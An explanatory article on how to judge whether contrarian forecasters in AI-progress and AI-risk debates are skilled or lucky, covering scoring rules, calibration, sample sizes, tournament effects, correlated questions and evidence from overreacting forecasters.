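# Telling skilled contrarian forecasters from lucky ones in debates about AI risk

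## What a contrarian forecast is and how forecasts are scored

A contrarian forecast differs greatly from what informed people expect at the time. People make many such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), because those who study it disagree by decades about when machines will match human workers, and disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. When one of these forecasts comes true, listeners have to decide how far to trust the same person's next one. The forecaster may have understood the subject better than others, or may have been lucky. If enough people make unusual forecasts, a few will be right whatever they know.

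In January 2025, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems and might need another year or year and a half. The Clay Mathematics Institute had posed seven of these problems in 2000, with a million dollars for each, and mathematicians had since solved one. On 8 September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had resolved a second, the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Press reports had named the same problem as DeepMind's target. Hassabis was therefore right about what AI would do, but his latest date was about two months too early and he was wrong about which company would do it. How much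 this should increase trust in Hassabis depends first on what other people expected at the time.

### Contrarian among whom, and when

A consensus here means the median or average forecast of a named group at a named date. The further a forecast is from the consensus, in either direction, the more contrarian it is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a project that collects numerical forecasts every month from computer scientists, economists and other experts. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert in August and September 2025 gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. That median is an example of a consensus.

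Whether a forecast is contrarian also depends on how widely the group's forecasts are spread. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster, gave 40% for 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. That is twice the panel's median, but a quarter of the experts had said 50% or more, so Mayland hardly counts as a dissenter.

Whether a forecast counts as contrarian can depend on the group it is compared with. Among AI safety specialists, it is a middle view to give a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all human jobs, by 2033. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026, and 2033 was their median date for a 50% chance. Among economists, the same forecast is an outlier. The Forecasting Research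 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put the LEAP experts' median at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Economists are one of the main professions on the LEAP panel, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic difference between their beliefs and those of the other experts.

Economists surveyed separately for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also gave lower odds than the summit's forecasters. On average, they gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The summit's median date for a 25% chance of AGI was that same year. The surveys defined their terms differently, but the summit's definition of AGI included manual jobs and LEAP's did not, so wording is unlikely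 to explain the seventeen-year gap between the summit's and LEAP's medians.

On some subjects, a profession has almost no consensus for a contrarian to reject. A text from the Australian Treasury (2026) says that economists have neglected human extinction because their standard tools suit marginal changes and risks that can be priced.

How contrarian a forecast is also depends on when it was made. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's AI model Claude. Days earlier the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus had been 2035, as Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. As late as July, the Metaculus estimate was in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and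 Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that many users of the site do not keep their forecasts current, so forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035. When a published consensus lags like this, someone who just reads the news sooner will look more contrarian than they are. OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts solving open problems on 6 October, so anyone who forecast an early proof after that day was being less contrarian than someone who had done so in 2024.

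Dissenters on AI risk can be more or less alarmed than the consensus, and which they are again depends on the group they are compared with. The median summit attendee gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. LEAP asked about a slightly different outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median LEAP expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Someone whose figure is 25% is therefore an alarmed dissenter compared with the LEAP panel but unremarkable at the summit. Someone at 2% is well within the panel's range but below all 59 summit answers, the lowest of which was 5%. The summit's organisers acknowledge that their sample leans towards people who already take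 these risks seriously, so agreement among attendees is weak evidence that they are right.

### From a claim to a score

Hassabis's remark had a date but no probability, so nobody can score it as it stands. A scorable forecast gives a statement a probability and resolution criteria, which are written rules for what will count as a yes. The question resolves when its outcome is known under those rules.

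A forecast's score can depend more on the question's rules than on the event itself. Mayland noticed that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, and that the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore lowered the forecast for 2027 to 2%. A proof announced in September 2026 cannot meet that condition before September 2028, so on Mayland's reading the 2027 question will resolve as no, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. Someone who had made a bold forecast of 60% for 2027 would get a bad score despite being right about the mathematics. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has different rules, requiring the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among seventeen forecasters there was December 2035.

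Once a question resolves, the usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, one who is certain and wrong every time gets 1, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25. Published figures follow several conventions. *Calibration in Context* (2026) adds up the squared differences for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, and some authors reverse the sign so that higher is better.

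The main alternative is the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Here the minus sign is removed, so lower is again better.

The table shows scores for three forecasts from the LEAP panel on its 2030 question: 10% (the lower quartile), 20% (the median) and 50% (the upper quartile). It gives scores for both outcomes because the question has not resolved, and the Clay Institute could still accept the Navier-Stokes result in time.

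| Forecast | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Log if yes | Log if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the answer is yes, the 50% forecaster does much better on both scores, despite having said only that yes and no were equally likely.

The two scores differ sharply near 0% and 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of zero and it happens, the penalty is 1 on the Brier score and infinite on the log score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this with a gambler who bets everything on the wrong result and can no longer play. The difference matters for AI risk because much of the debate concerns small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. On the Brier score, this error adds very little expected loss, exactly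 as much as saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. On the log score, it adds about 87 times as much as that second error.

Another advantage of the log score is that, when a question has more than two possible answers, it depends only on the probability given to the correct one. In MacKay's example of a football match that Brazil wins, one forecaster gave 55% to a Brazil win, 45% to a draw and 0% to a defeat, while another gave 50%, 30% and 20%. The Brier score ranks the second forecaster higher, even though the first gave the actual result a higher probability, because it also counts how the remaining probability was divided between the other results. This cannot happen on a yes-or-no question.

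### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. Someone who believes 20% expects a score of 0.16 by forecasting 20%, 0.20 by forecasting 0%, and 0.25 by forecasting 50%. If the score were the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the same person would do best by forecasting 0%. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Brier himself pointed out that forecasters could not game the score.

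Forecasters can still game a prize that goes only to first place. MacKay describes this happening in the football forecasting tournaments that the mathematics department at the University of York has long run, and in which MacKay has competed. Players just behind the leader have reason to replace their honest probabilities with extreme ones and hope to get lucky. MacKay was leading near the end of the first tournament and did the reverse, submitting cautious numbers close to the bookmakers' odds to protect the lead. Public reputation resembles a winner-takes-all prize, because an unknown commentator who believes an event is 30% likely and announces 95% may become famous if it happens and will lose little if it does not. A proper score therefore protects against exaggeration only where somebody keeps the whole record and rewards people in proportion to it.

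### Calibration and discrimination

An average score mixes together different virtues. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, whose work *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) identifies as the first of its kind, split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration and discrimination are computed by first grouping the questions by the probability the forecaster stated. Miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all questions. If 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen, that group adds nothing to miscalibration. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of events that happened, also averaged over all questions. It is large when the forecaster has separated likely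 events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall share, and depends only on the questions.

In an invented example, 30 of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 30% every time. Another says 10% for 60 of the events, of which 6 happen, and 60% for the other 40, of which 24 happen. A third sorts the events the same way but exaggerates, saying 0% for the group of 60 and 90% for the group of 40.

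| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% or 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0% or 90% | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.192 |

The forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events to expect. The exaggerator knows as much as the best of the three but loses most of that advantage in scoring, and all of it on the log score, because six events given 0% happened. It is worth checking whether a dissenter exaggerates, because listeners can correct for it. If a long enough record shows that events a dissenter puts at 90% happen about 60% of the time, listeners can read that 90% as 60%. They can't make a similar correction for a forecaster who cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones.

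### Measuring a dissenter against the consensus

The uncertainty term also means that scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly. A forecaster who knows only the long-run frequency of rain scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days, but 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. Rescaling by difficulty helps somewhat, but MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different tournaments.

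People still compare forecasters who answered different questions. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) discusses ForecastBench, which scores humans and AI systems on an index where 100 is perfect and constant 50% forecasts earn 50. Superforecasters, generalists selected for top accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments, scored 68.9, and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8. But the humans had answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems were answering different ones. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, though its team acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

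For a contrarian the remedy is to score the consensus on the same questions, with forecasts from the same dates, and subtract. If the consensus is c, the dissenter's forecast q and the outcome o, the gain on one question is

(c − o)² − (q − o)² = (c − q)(c + q − 2o)

A positive average gain means that the dissenter beat the consensus. Forecasts that match the consensus add nothing to the total, however many there are. On LEAP's 2030 question, a forecaster at 50% against the panel's 20% will gain 0.39 if the answer is yes and lose 0.21 if it is no. Dissenters should expect to gain whenever the true probability is closer to their forecast than to the consensus, which here means above 35%, so they don't need to have the exact figure right. One question cannot settle whether the true probability was above 35%, and settling it takes more questions than most people guess.

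There are few such questions about AI risk. LEAP's catastrophe forecasts run to 2100, and human extinction could happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecasts. Many of the claims people remember also lack a date or a probability. In September 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public with talk of AI solving the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians have since checked Alpöge's proof by computer. The employee's hope came true, but in Häggström's account of the exchange, neither side gave a number that anyone could now score.

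## How many resolved questions it takes to separate skill from luck

On a short list of questions, even a forecaster who knew the exact probability of every event would often lose to someone who did not. Whether an event happens is partly chance, and with so few questions, chance affects the scores far more than skill does.

### Luck and skill on one question

If an event has a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. A slightly worse forecaster who says 60% gets 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, which averages 0.26. The error of ten percentage points therefore worsens the average score by only 0.01, while the outcome of any single question moves the worse forecaster's score 0.1 above or below that average, ten times as much.

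MacKay derives these figures by splitting the score into three parts. If p is the true probability, q the forecast and o the outcome (1 or 0), then

(q − o)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − 2q)(o − p)

The first two terms add up to the expected score, and (q − p)² is the penalty for misjudging the probability. The last term is luck, which averages zero because the outcome averages p. It is zero for a forecast of 50%, and the further a forecast is from 50%, the more its score depends on luck.

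Over N questions the average penalty stays the same, while the standard deviation of the luck (its typical distance from zero) shrinks by a factor of √N. After 100 questions it equals the penalty, 0.01. The luck roughly follows a bell curve, and about 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation above the middle, so the worse forecaster still beats the perfect one about 16% of the time. This happens when more than 55 of the 100 events occur, instead of the expected 50. A ten-question contest is not much better than a coin toss at identifying the better forecaster, because the worse one wins about 38% of the time. After 400 questions the penalty equals two standard deviations, and the worse forecaster wins about 2% of the time.

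### A dissenter against the consensus

Nobody knows the true probability of a mathematical breakthrough or a new law, so no real contest includes MacKay's perfect forecaster. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) explains why people can still measure relative skill. Everyone who answers the same questions faces the same p(1 − p) term, so subtracting one forecaster's score from another's cancels it and leaves, on average, the difference between their squared errors. Aldous and Bruss exclude unlikely events with large consequences, for which they think squared error is the wrong measure. Their argument therefore covers ordinary questions about AI progress but not whether extinction has a 2% or a 25% chance.

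Subtracting one forecaster's score from the other's also removes some of the luck, because a surprising outcome tends to lower both forecasters' accuracy. The statistical appendix to *ForecastBench* (2024) gives an extreme example where one AI model beats another by the same tiny amount on every question. The difference is constant even though each model's own scores may vary widely, so a test on the differences would identify the better model however small the gap.

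Real differences do vary, and MacKay finds a limit on how much. On a question where the consensus is c and the dissenter says q, the dissenter's gain has two possible values, one for yes and one for no, and they lie 2(c − q) apart. The standard deviation of the gain is therefore at most the size of the disagreement, and it gets close to that maximum when the true probability is near 50%. Over N questions, the standard deviation of the average gain is at most

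d / √N

where d is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of forecasts (square each difference, average the squares and take the root). MacKay treats a gap of more than two standard deviations as good evidence of a real difference in ability. For two forecasters who typically differ by 0.1, that means a gap of 0.02 over 100 questions.

A contrarian might differ from the consensus by 0.3 on every question, for example by saying 80% when the consensus is 50%. The contrarian can expect to gain 0.3², or 0.09, per question if all their probabilities are right, and to lose 0.09 per question if the consensus probabilities are right instead. The percentages in the table come from MacKay's formula and are approximate, because they assume a bell curve and the maximum amount of luck.

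| Resolved questions | Standard deviation of average gain | Gain needed for two standard deviations | Chance that a contrarian who is right gets there | Chance that a contrarian who is wrong still beats the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.19 | 15% | 17% |
| 25 | 0.060 | 0.12 | 31% | 7% |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.06 | 84% | 0.1% |

Ten questions will rarely be enough to separate skill from luck, since even a contrarian who is right about everything has only a 15% chance of reaching the threshold. Ten questions still provide some evidence, because a contrarian who is right finishes ahead of the consensus about 83% of the time, compared with about 17% for one who is wrong.

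Smaller disagreements take many more questions to test, because the expected gain grows with the square of the disagreement while the effect of luck grows only in proportion to it. If the dissenter is right, their expected gain reaches two standard deviations after 4/d² questions, where d is the size of the disagreement. That comes to 400 questions for a disagreement of 0.1, 44 for 0.3 and 16 for 0.5. Only questions on which the dissenter and the consensus disagree count towards these totals, so someone who has answered 100 questions and agreed with the consensus on 90 has provided ten questions' worth of evidence. If the true probability is halfway between the dissenter's forecast and the consensus, neither will gain a lasting lead, however many questions are resolved.

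A dissenter who is right has only an even chance of passing these thresholds. Researchers usually plan for enough observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) did this calculation in *Foresight Arena* for a benchmark that scores AI agents against prices on the prediction market Polymarket. Detecting an average gain of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting a gain of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. A forecaster would average a gain of 0.02 by differing from the market price by 0.14 each time and being exactly right. The contrarian who differs by 0.3 needs about 90 questions for the same 80% chance.

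MacKay won a forecasting tournament at York on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, finishing 0.002 ahead of a head of department who had copied the bookmakers' odds and so in effect submitted the consensus. By MacKay's rule of thumb, the winner of such a tournament is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin exceeds 0.02. MacKay concludes that the win was probably luck.

### Why the winner of a large field is often not the best

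So far the comparison has been between two forecasters chosen before anyone saw the results. In practice, people tend to notice a forecaster because they came top of a large group, so luck explains more of their success.

*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) analysed a contest in which 57 people forecast 64 matches. The researchers kept everyone's forecasts fixed and repeatedly simulated the match results, assuming the contest winner's forecasts were the true probabilities. Even with that advantage, the winner came first in only 28% of the simulations and would have needed about 576 matches, or nine World Cups, to have a 95% chance of coming first. When the researchers instead treated the third-placed person's forecasts as the true probabilities, that person came first in about 6% of the simulations and would have needed about 1,024 matches for the same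 chance.

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), the statistician David Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 yes-or-no questions. The true probabilities ran from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, with ten questions at each level. Each simulated contestant had a fixed typical error. A contestant with an error of ten points would state a probability either ten points too high or ten points too low, at random and independently on each question, without going below 0% or above 100%.

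In one-on-one contests, the better forecaster usually won. A contestant with a typical error of 5 points beat one with an error of 10 points 77% of the time, and a contestant with an error of 10 points beat one with an error of 20 points 92% of the time. Aldous then put 300 contestants into a single tournament, with errors spread evenly from zero to 30 points. The most accurate contestants never won, and the winner was most often someone who ranked around 100th in true accuracy.

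This happens because the best contestants make nearly the same forecasts, all close to the true probabilities. Their scores are therefore almost identical, and they count in effect as one entry in the contest. The less accurate contestants' forecasts vary more. Most of these contestants score worse, but among so many, a few will happen to have made most of their errors in the direction of what happened.

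Aldous gives a simple version in which every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster averages exactly 0.25. Contestants who say 40% or 60% at random expect 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, and those who say 30% or 70% expect 0.29, with a standard deviation of about 0.018. With hundreds of contestants, somebody will probably score about three standard deviations better than expected, so the winning score should be around 0.23, which is better than a perfect forecaster can get in this tournament.

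How far this applies to real contests depends on how good the best forecasters are. When Aldous gave even the best contestants an error of 10 or 15 points, the more accurate ones won more often than the less accurate, though less reliably than one might guess. Aldous therefore takes winning as strong evidence of ability only when the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. They may well not be that close on questions about AI, so the extreme form of the paradox is less of a worry there than the milder one. Aldous also thinks the simulation is unrealistic in treating contestants' errors as independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction, which should make a field of 300 behave like a smaller one.

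A variant of the simulation is closer to the debate about AI. Half the contestants overestimated every probability and half underestimated them, each by a varying amount. Someone near the top in accuracy was likely to win when events happened about as often as their true probabilities implied, but some of the biased contestants won by luck when unusually many or unusually few events happened. Similarly, if one camp of AI forecasters always expects more to happen than the consensus does and another always expects less, a couple of eventful years can put a member of the first camp on top, and a couple of quiet years can put a member of the second there, even if neither camp has special insight.

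Contests with fewer questions are worse at separating skill from luck. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) considers a contest with 200 forecasters and ten questions, and concludes that the top three places might owe as much to luck as to skill. In some such contests, being closer to the true probabilities even lowers a forecaster's chance of a top place. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest for people and AI systems, has about fifty questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten of the interim summer standings. One would expect that much turnover if luck decided many of the places, but it doesn't rule out skill. Some forecasters in the large geopolitical tournaments have stayed accurate from year to year.

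### Forty questions that are worth three

The calculations above assume that the questions are independent. Questions about AI progress rarely are, because the same few causes, such as investment, computing power and the release of a stronger model, affect many of them at once. OpenAI's release in October 2026 of solutions to hundreds of open problems is an extreme case. Someone who had separately forecast forty of those solutions would have been right forty times, mostly for the same reason.

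Statisticians can put a number on the loss. If the gains on any two questions have an average correlation of r, then N questions carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of questions. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is 1 + (N − 1)r times as large as it would be if the questions were independent. Forty questions with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 40/12.7, or about three. The correlation that matters is between the dissenter's gains, so questions on quite different subjects can still be correlated if the dissenter's forecasts on all of them rest on one belief about how fast AI will improve.

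| Average correlation | 40 questions are worth | 400 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 13.6 | 19.1 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Asking more questions of the same kind helps little, as the right-hand column shows. The effective number of questions can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 when the correlation r is 0.3. Even with a correlation of 0.05, which few people would notice in a list of forecasts, 400 questions are equivalent to fewer than twenty independent ones.

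A contrarian who differs from the consensus by 0.3 and is wrong has only about a 3% chance of being ahead after forty independent questions, but about a 30% chance if the correlation between the questions is 0.3. Repeated success on related questions therefore adds little evidence of skill, whether the forecaster is a critic of AI who predicted disappointments or an enthusiast who predicted successes.

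Nobody knows r in advance, but a scorer can estimate its effect from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which is about testing language models, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The scorer groups related questions and checks whether results within a group tend to fall on the same side of the overall average. The more they do, the wider the margin of error. If the results within each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, every question counts in full. The method needs a good number of separate groups, and the forecasts of someone known only for views on AI may form just one or two.

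Many published comparisons don't account for correlation between questions. *ForecastBench* acknowledges that its tests treat questions as independent and so may overstate how confidently one can tell two models apart. It considers this somewhat less of a concern because its questions come from many fields, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who has forecast only AI progress.

### When a contest cannot tell two groups apart

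In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026), Ben Wilson of Metaculus reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the top ten AI forecasting bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome to the bots' probability for it. The gap is tiny, equivalent to the professionals giving the actual outcome 50.13% when the bots gave it 50%.

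The p-value for this gap is 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equal in ability, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur 93.5% of the time. So the result gives no reason to think the professionals were better.

The p-value of 0.935 is calculated by assuming that the teams are equal, so it can't be read as the probability that they are. The range of gaps that fit the data is more informative. A gap of 0.26 points with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% range runs from a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals to a lead of about 6 for the bots. Wilson also found that four of the ten professionals beat every bot, which is consistent with a human lead.

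To show that two groups are equal for practical purposes, one has to choose the largest gap that would be too small to matter and show that the whole range lies within it. Suppose that limit is five points, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 50% and 52.5%. The summer result fails because its range extends past five points in both directions. The spring 2026 result narrowly passes, since the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a range from 4.9 points in their favour to 2.4 in the bots' favour.

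About a hundred questions can be enough when the gap is large. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points over 93 questions, with a range of 11 to 29 points, all in their favour. The bots' improvement between then and spring 2026 is too large to attribute to luck. Their further improvement from spring to summer, from 1.25 points behind to 0.26, could easily be luck (p = 0.784), though on a chart it would look like part of a steady climb. If results vary from question to question as much as they did in spring, detecting a true gap of 0.26 points with 80% probability would take nearly 40,000 questions.

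Metaculus also avoided Aldous's problem. In spring it chose the ten bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered, then compared the two teams on a separate set. A bot that made the team by luck was no more likely than the others to be lucky on the second set. Anyone judging a famous forecaster can do the same by scoring only the predictions that came after the one that made them famous.

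Dissenters on AI mostly have far shorter records than these teams. Suppose a dissenter's probabilities differ from the consensus by 0.3 on twenty independent questions, and both end with the same score. The margin of error is about 0.13 on either side. The dissenter would expect to gain 0.09 on the consensus if all their probabilities were right and to lose 0.09 if all were wrong, so the record is compatible with both. This is one reason to shrink a score from a short record towards the average before relying on it.

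## Why one correct extreme prediction says little about skill

Dissenters usually become known for one startling prediction that came true rather than for a long scored record. Jerker Denrell, a behavioural scientist at Warwick Business School, and Christina Fang, a management professor at New York University, argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that such a success can even be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and three years of forecasts by professional economists.

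### How overreaction leads to correct extreme calls

Extreme outcomes are rare and forecasters' information is noisy, so a dramatic early sign more often reflects an ordinary outcome plus a lot of noise than a coming extreme one. Forecasters who allow for this move their forecasts towards the average and seldom predict anything extreme. Forecasters who overreact take the sign at face value. Fang says in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that they are more likely to make extreme predictions. They therefore also make many of the extreme predictions that come true.

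An invented example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an outcome above 2 counts as extreme, which happens about 2.3% of the time. Each forecaster sees a signal s, which is the outcome plus random noise with variance v. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is

s / (1 + v)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a careful forecaster's prediction is half the signal. A careful forecaster therefore predicts an extreme outcome only when the signal is above 4, while an overreactor, who just repeats the signal, does so when it is above 2. The table also includes a careful forecaster with better information, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

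| Forecaster | Average squared error | Share of extreme outcomes predicted | Share of extreme predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, poor information | 0.50 | 6% | 61% |
| Overreacting, poor information | 1.00 | 64% | 18% |
| Careful, good information | 0.20 | 40% | 72% |

The overreactor's average error is as large as that of someone who ignores the signal and always forecasts 0. But the overreactor predicts ten times as many of the extreme outcomes as the careful forecaster with the same information, and more than the best forecaster of the three.

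A correct extreme prediction is evidence of skill if skilled forecasters predict a larger share of extreme events than unskilled ones do, and evidence against it if they predict a smaller share. In the example, well-informed forecasters predict 40% of extreme events. If the poorly informed forecasters are just as careful, they predict about 6%, so a correct prediction multiplies the odds that a forecaster is well informed by about six. If they all overreact, they predict 64%, and a correct prediction cuts those odds by more than a third. In a mixed group, a correct prediction raises the odds as long as fewer than about 59% of the poorly informed forecasters overreact.

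The amount of noise matters too, because an outstanding result is good evidence of ability where luck plays little part. In the 2013 interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell contrasts trading shares with the Olympic 100 metres, where nobody qualifies without the necessary skill. Denrell also defends the people who expected Elvis Presley and the Beatles to fail, since the evidence available then probably pointed that way. Someone who had predicted that these musicians would outsell every other artist would have been right without good grounds.

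### The experiments and the economists

In the laboratory experiments, people whose extreme predictions came true were on average the worst predictors. Denrell thinks personality explains much of this, because people who like risk and nonconformity make unusual predictions whether or not they have reason to.

The field data came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which asked about fifty economists every six months to forecast figures such as inflation and interest rates. According to the podcast Freakonomics, the study covered seven consecutive surveys, which ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005. An outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average forecast. If the average forecast for inflation was 2%, for example, an outcome above 2.4% or below 1.6% was extreme. Denrell and Fang calculated how often each economist's forecast had also been more than 20% away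 from the average when the outcome was extreme.

Economists who had correctly predicted more of the extreme outcomes tended to have larger average forecast errors (the correlation was 0.53). The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record, missing the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists.

The threshold for counting a forecast as "extreme" was low. Someone who forecasts 2.5% when others say 2% dissents much less than someone who expects human-level AI decades before other people do. The mechanism should be stronger for bolder predictions, because a careful forecaster needs more evidence before making one, but the *Wall Street Journal* data can't confirm that.

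Denrell's favourite example is the economist Sung Won Sohn, who came closest to the actual outcome in the last period studied. Sohn was one of the few to predict high inflation, and credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55, which makes the correct forecast look lucky. Sohn had done better in other rankings. According to Sohn's university biography in LMU's *Media Expertise*, Bloomberg News had listed Sohn among the five most accurate forecasters in the United States in 2001, and another publisher had ranked Sohn first for the western states in 2002. A few rankings, good or bad, can't establish whether Sohn was skilled. The correlation across all the economists is better evidence than any one economist's record.

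### Whether three years of data are enough

A reviewer on the trading blog Daily Speculations objected that the measure has the result built into it, since people whose forecasts are often far from the average will naturally have large errors. But that is close to what Denrell and Fang set out to show. They counted correct extreme forecasts, each of which by itself lowers an economist's average error. The economists with many correct extreme forecasts had worse averages because they had made so many other extreme forecasts that failed.

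The reviewer's other objection, that three years are too few, is more serious. With fifty independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.53 would have a 95% range of about 0.3 to 0.7, so chance differences between individuals are unlikely to explain it. But all fifty forecast the same few numbers in the same seven periods. If two or three of the surprises had gone the other way, different people would have had the hits, and their overall record might have been different too.

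Other research supports the assumption that forecasters overreact. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, tested whether economists' forecast errors could be predicted from their latest revisions. An economist whose forecasts tend to be too high after upward revisions is overreacting to news. Individual forecasters typically overreacted, while the consensus typically moved too little. The second result gives dissenters some support, since a person who moves further than the consensus will sometimes be right to do so.

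How much people overreact also depends on the strength of the evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment in which people read too much into weak signals and too little into strong ones. Both mistakes were larger among less experienced and less cognitively sophisticated participants. An extreme call based on weak evidence, such as a factory visit, is therefore more suspect than an equally extreme one based on strong evidence, and listeners should ask for the reasons before the outcome is known.

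The kind of years studied may matter more than the number. Goodspeed (2022), in *Trust the Experts?*, compared professionals' and ordinary consumers' inflation forecasts from 1960 to 2022. The average professional was generally more accurate when inflation was low and stable, but the average consumer did better when it was high or moving from one regime to another, with a threshold at about 3.5%. US consumer price inflation averaged less than that in every calendar year from 2002 to 2005, so Denrell and Fang ranked their economists mostly on calm conditions. Goodspeed compared two groups and did not directly test lone dissenters, but the results show that a ranking from calm years can reverse in turbulent ones. An average over mostly calm years could therefore undervalue someone who forecasts well in turbulent ones.

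### Counting false alarms

Suppose that 1,000 commentators follow a field in which crises are rare. Twenty of them are skilled and foresee half of the crises. Another 100 predict a crisis in every period, and the remaining 880 never predict one. When a crisis comes, 110 commentators will have been right, but only 10 of them will be skilled. A correct prediction therefore raises the chance that a commentator is skilled from 2% to 9%, which is still a poor reason to trust someone.

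After a second crisis, five of the skilled people will have predicted both, along with all 100 alarmists. The skilled share of those with a perfect record therefore falls to less than 5%. Denrell says in the interview that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke, and that is correct for a group like this one.

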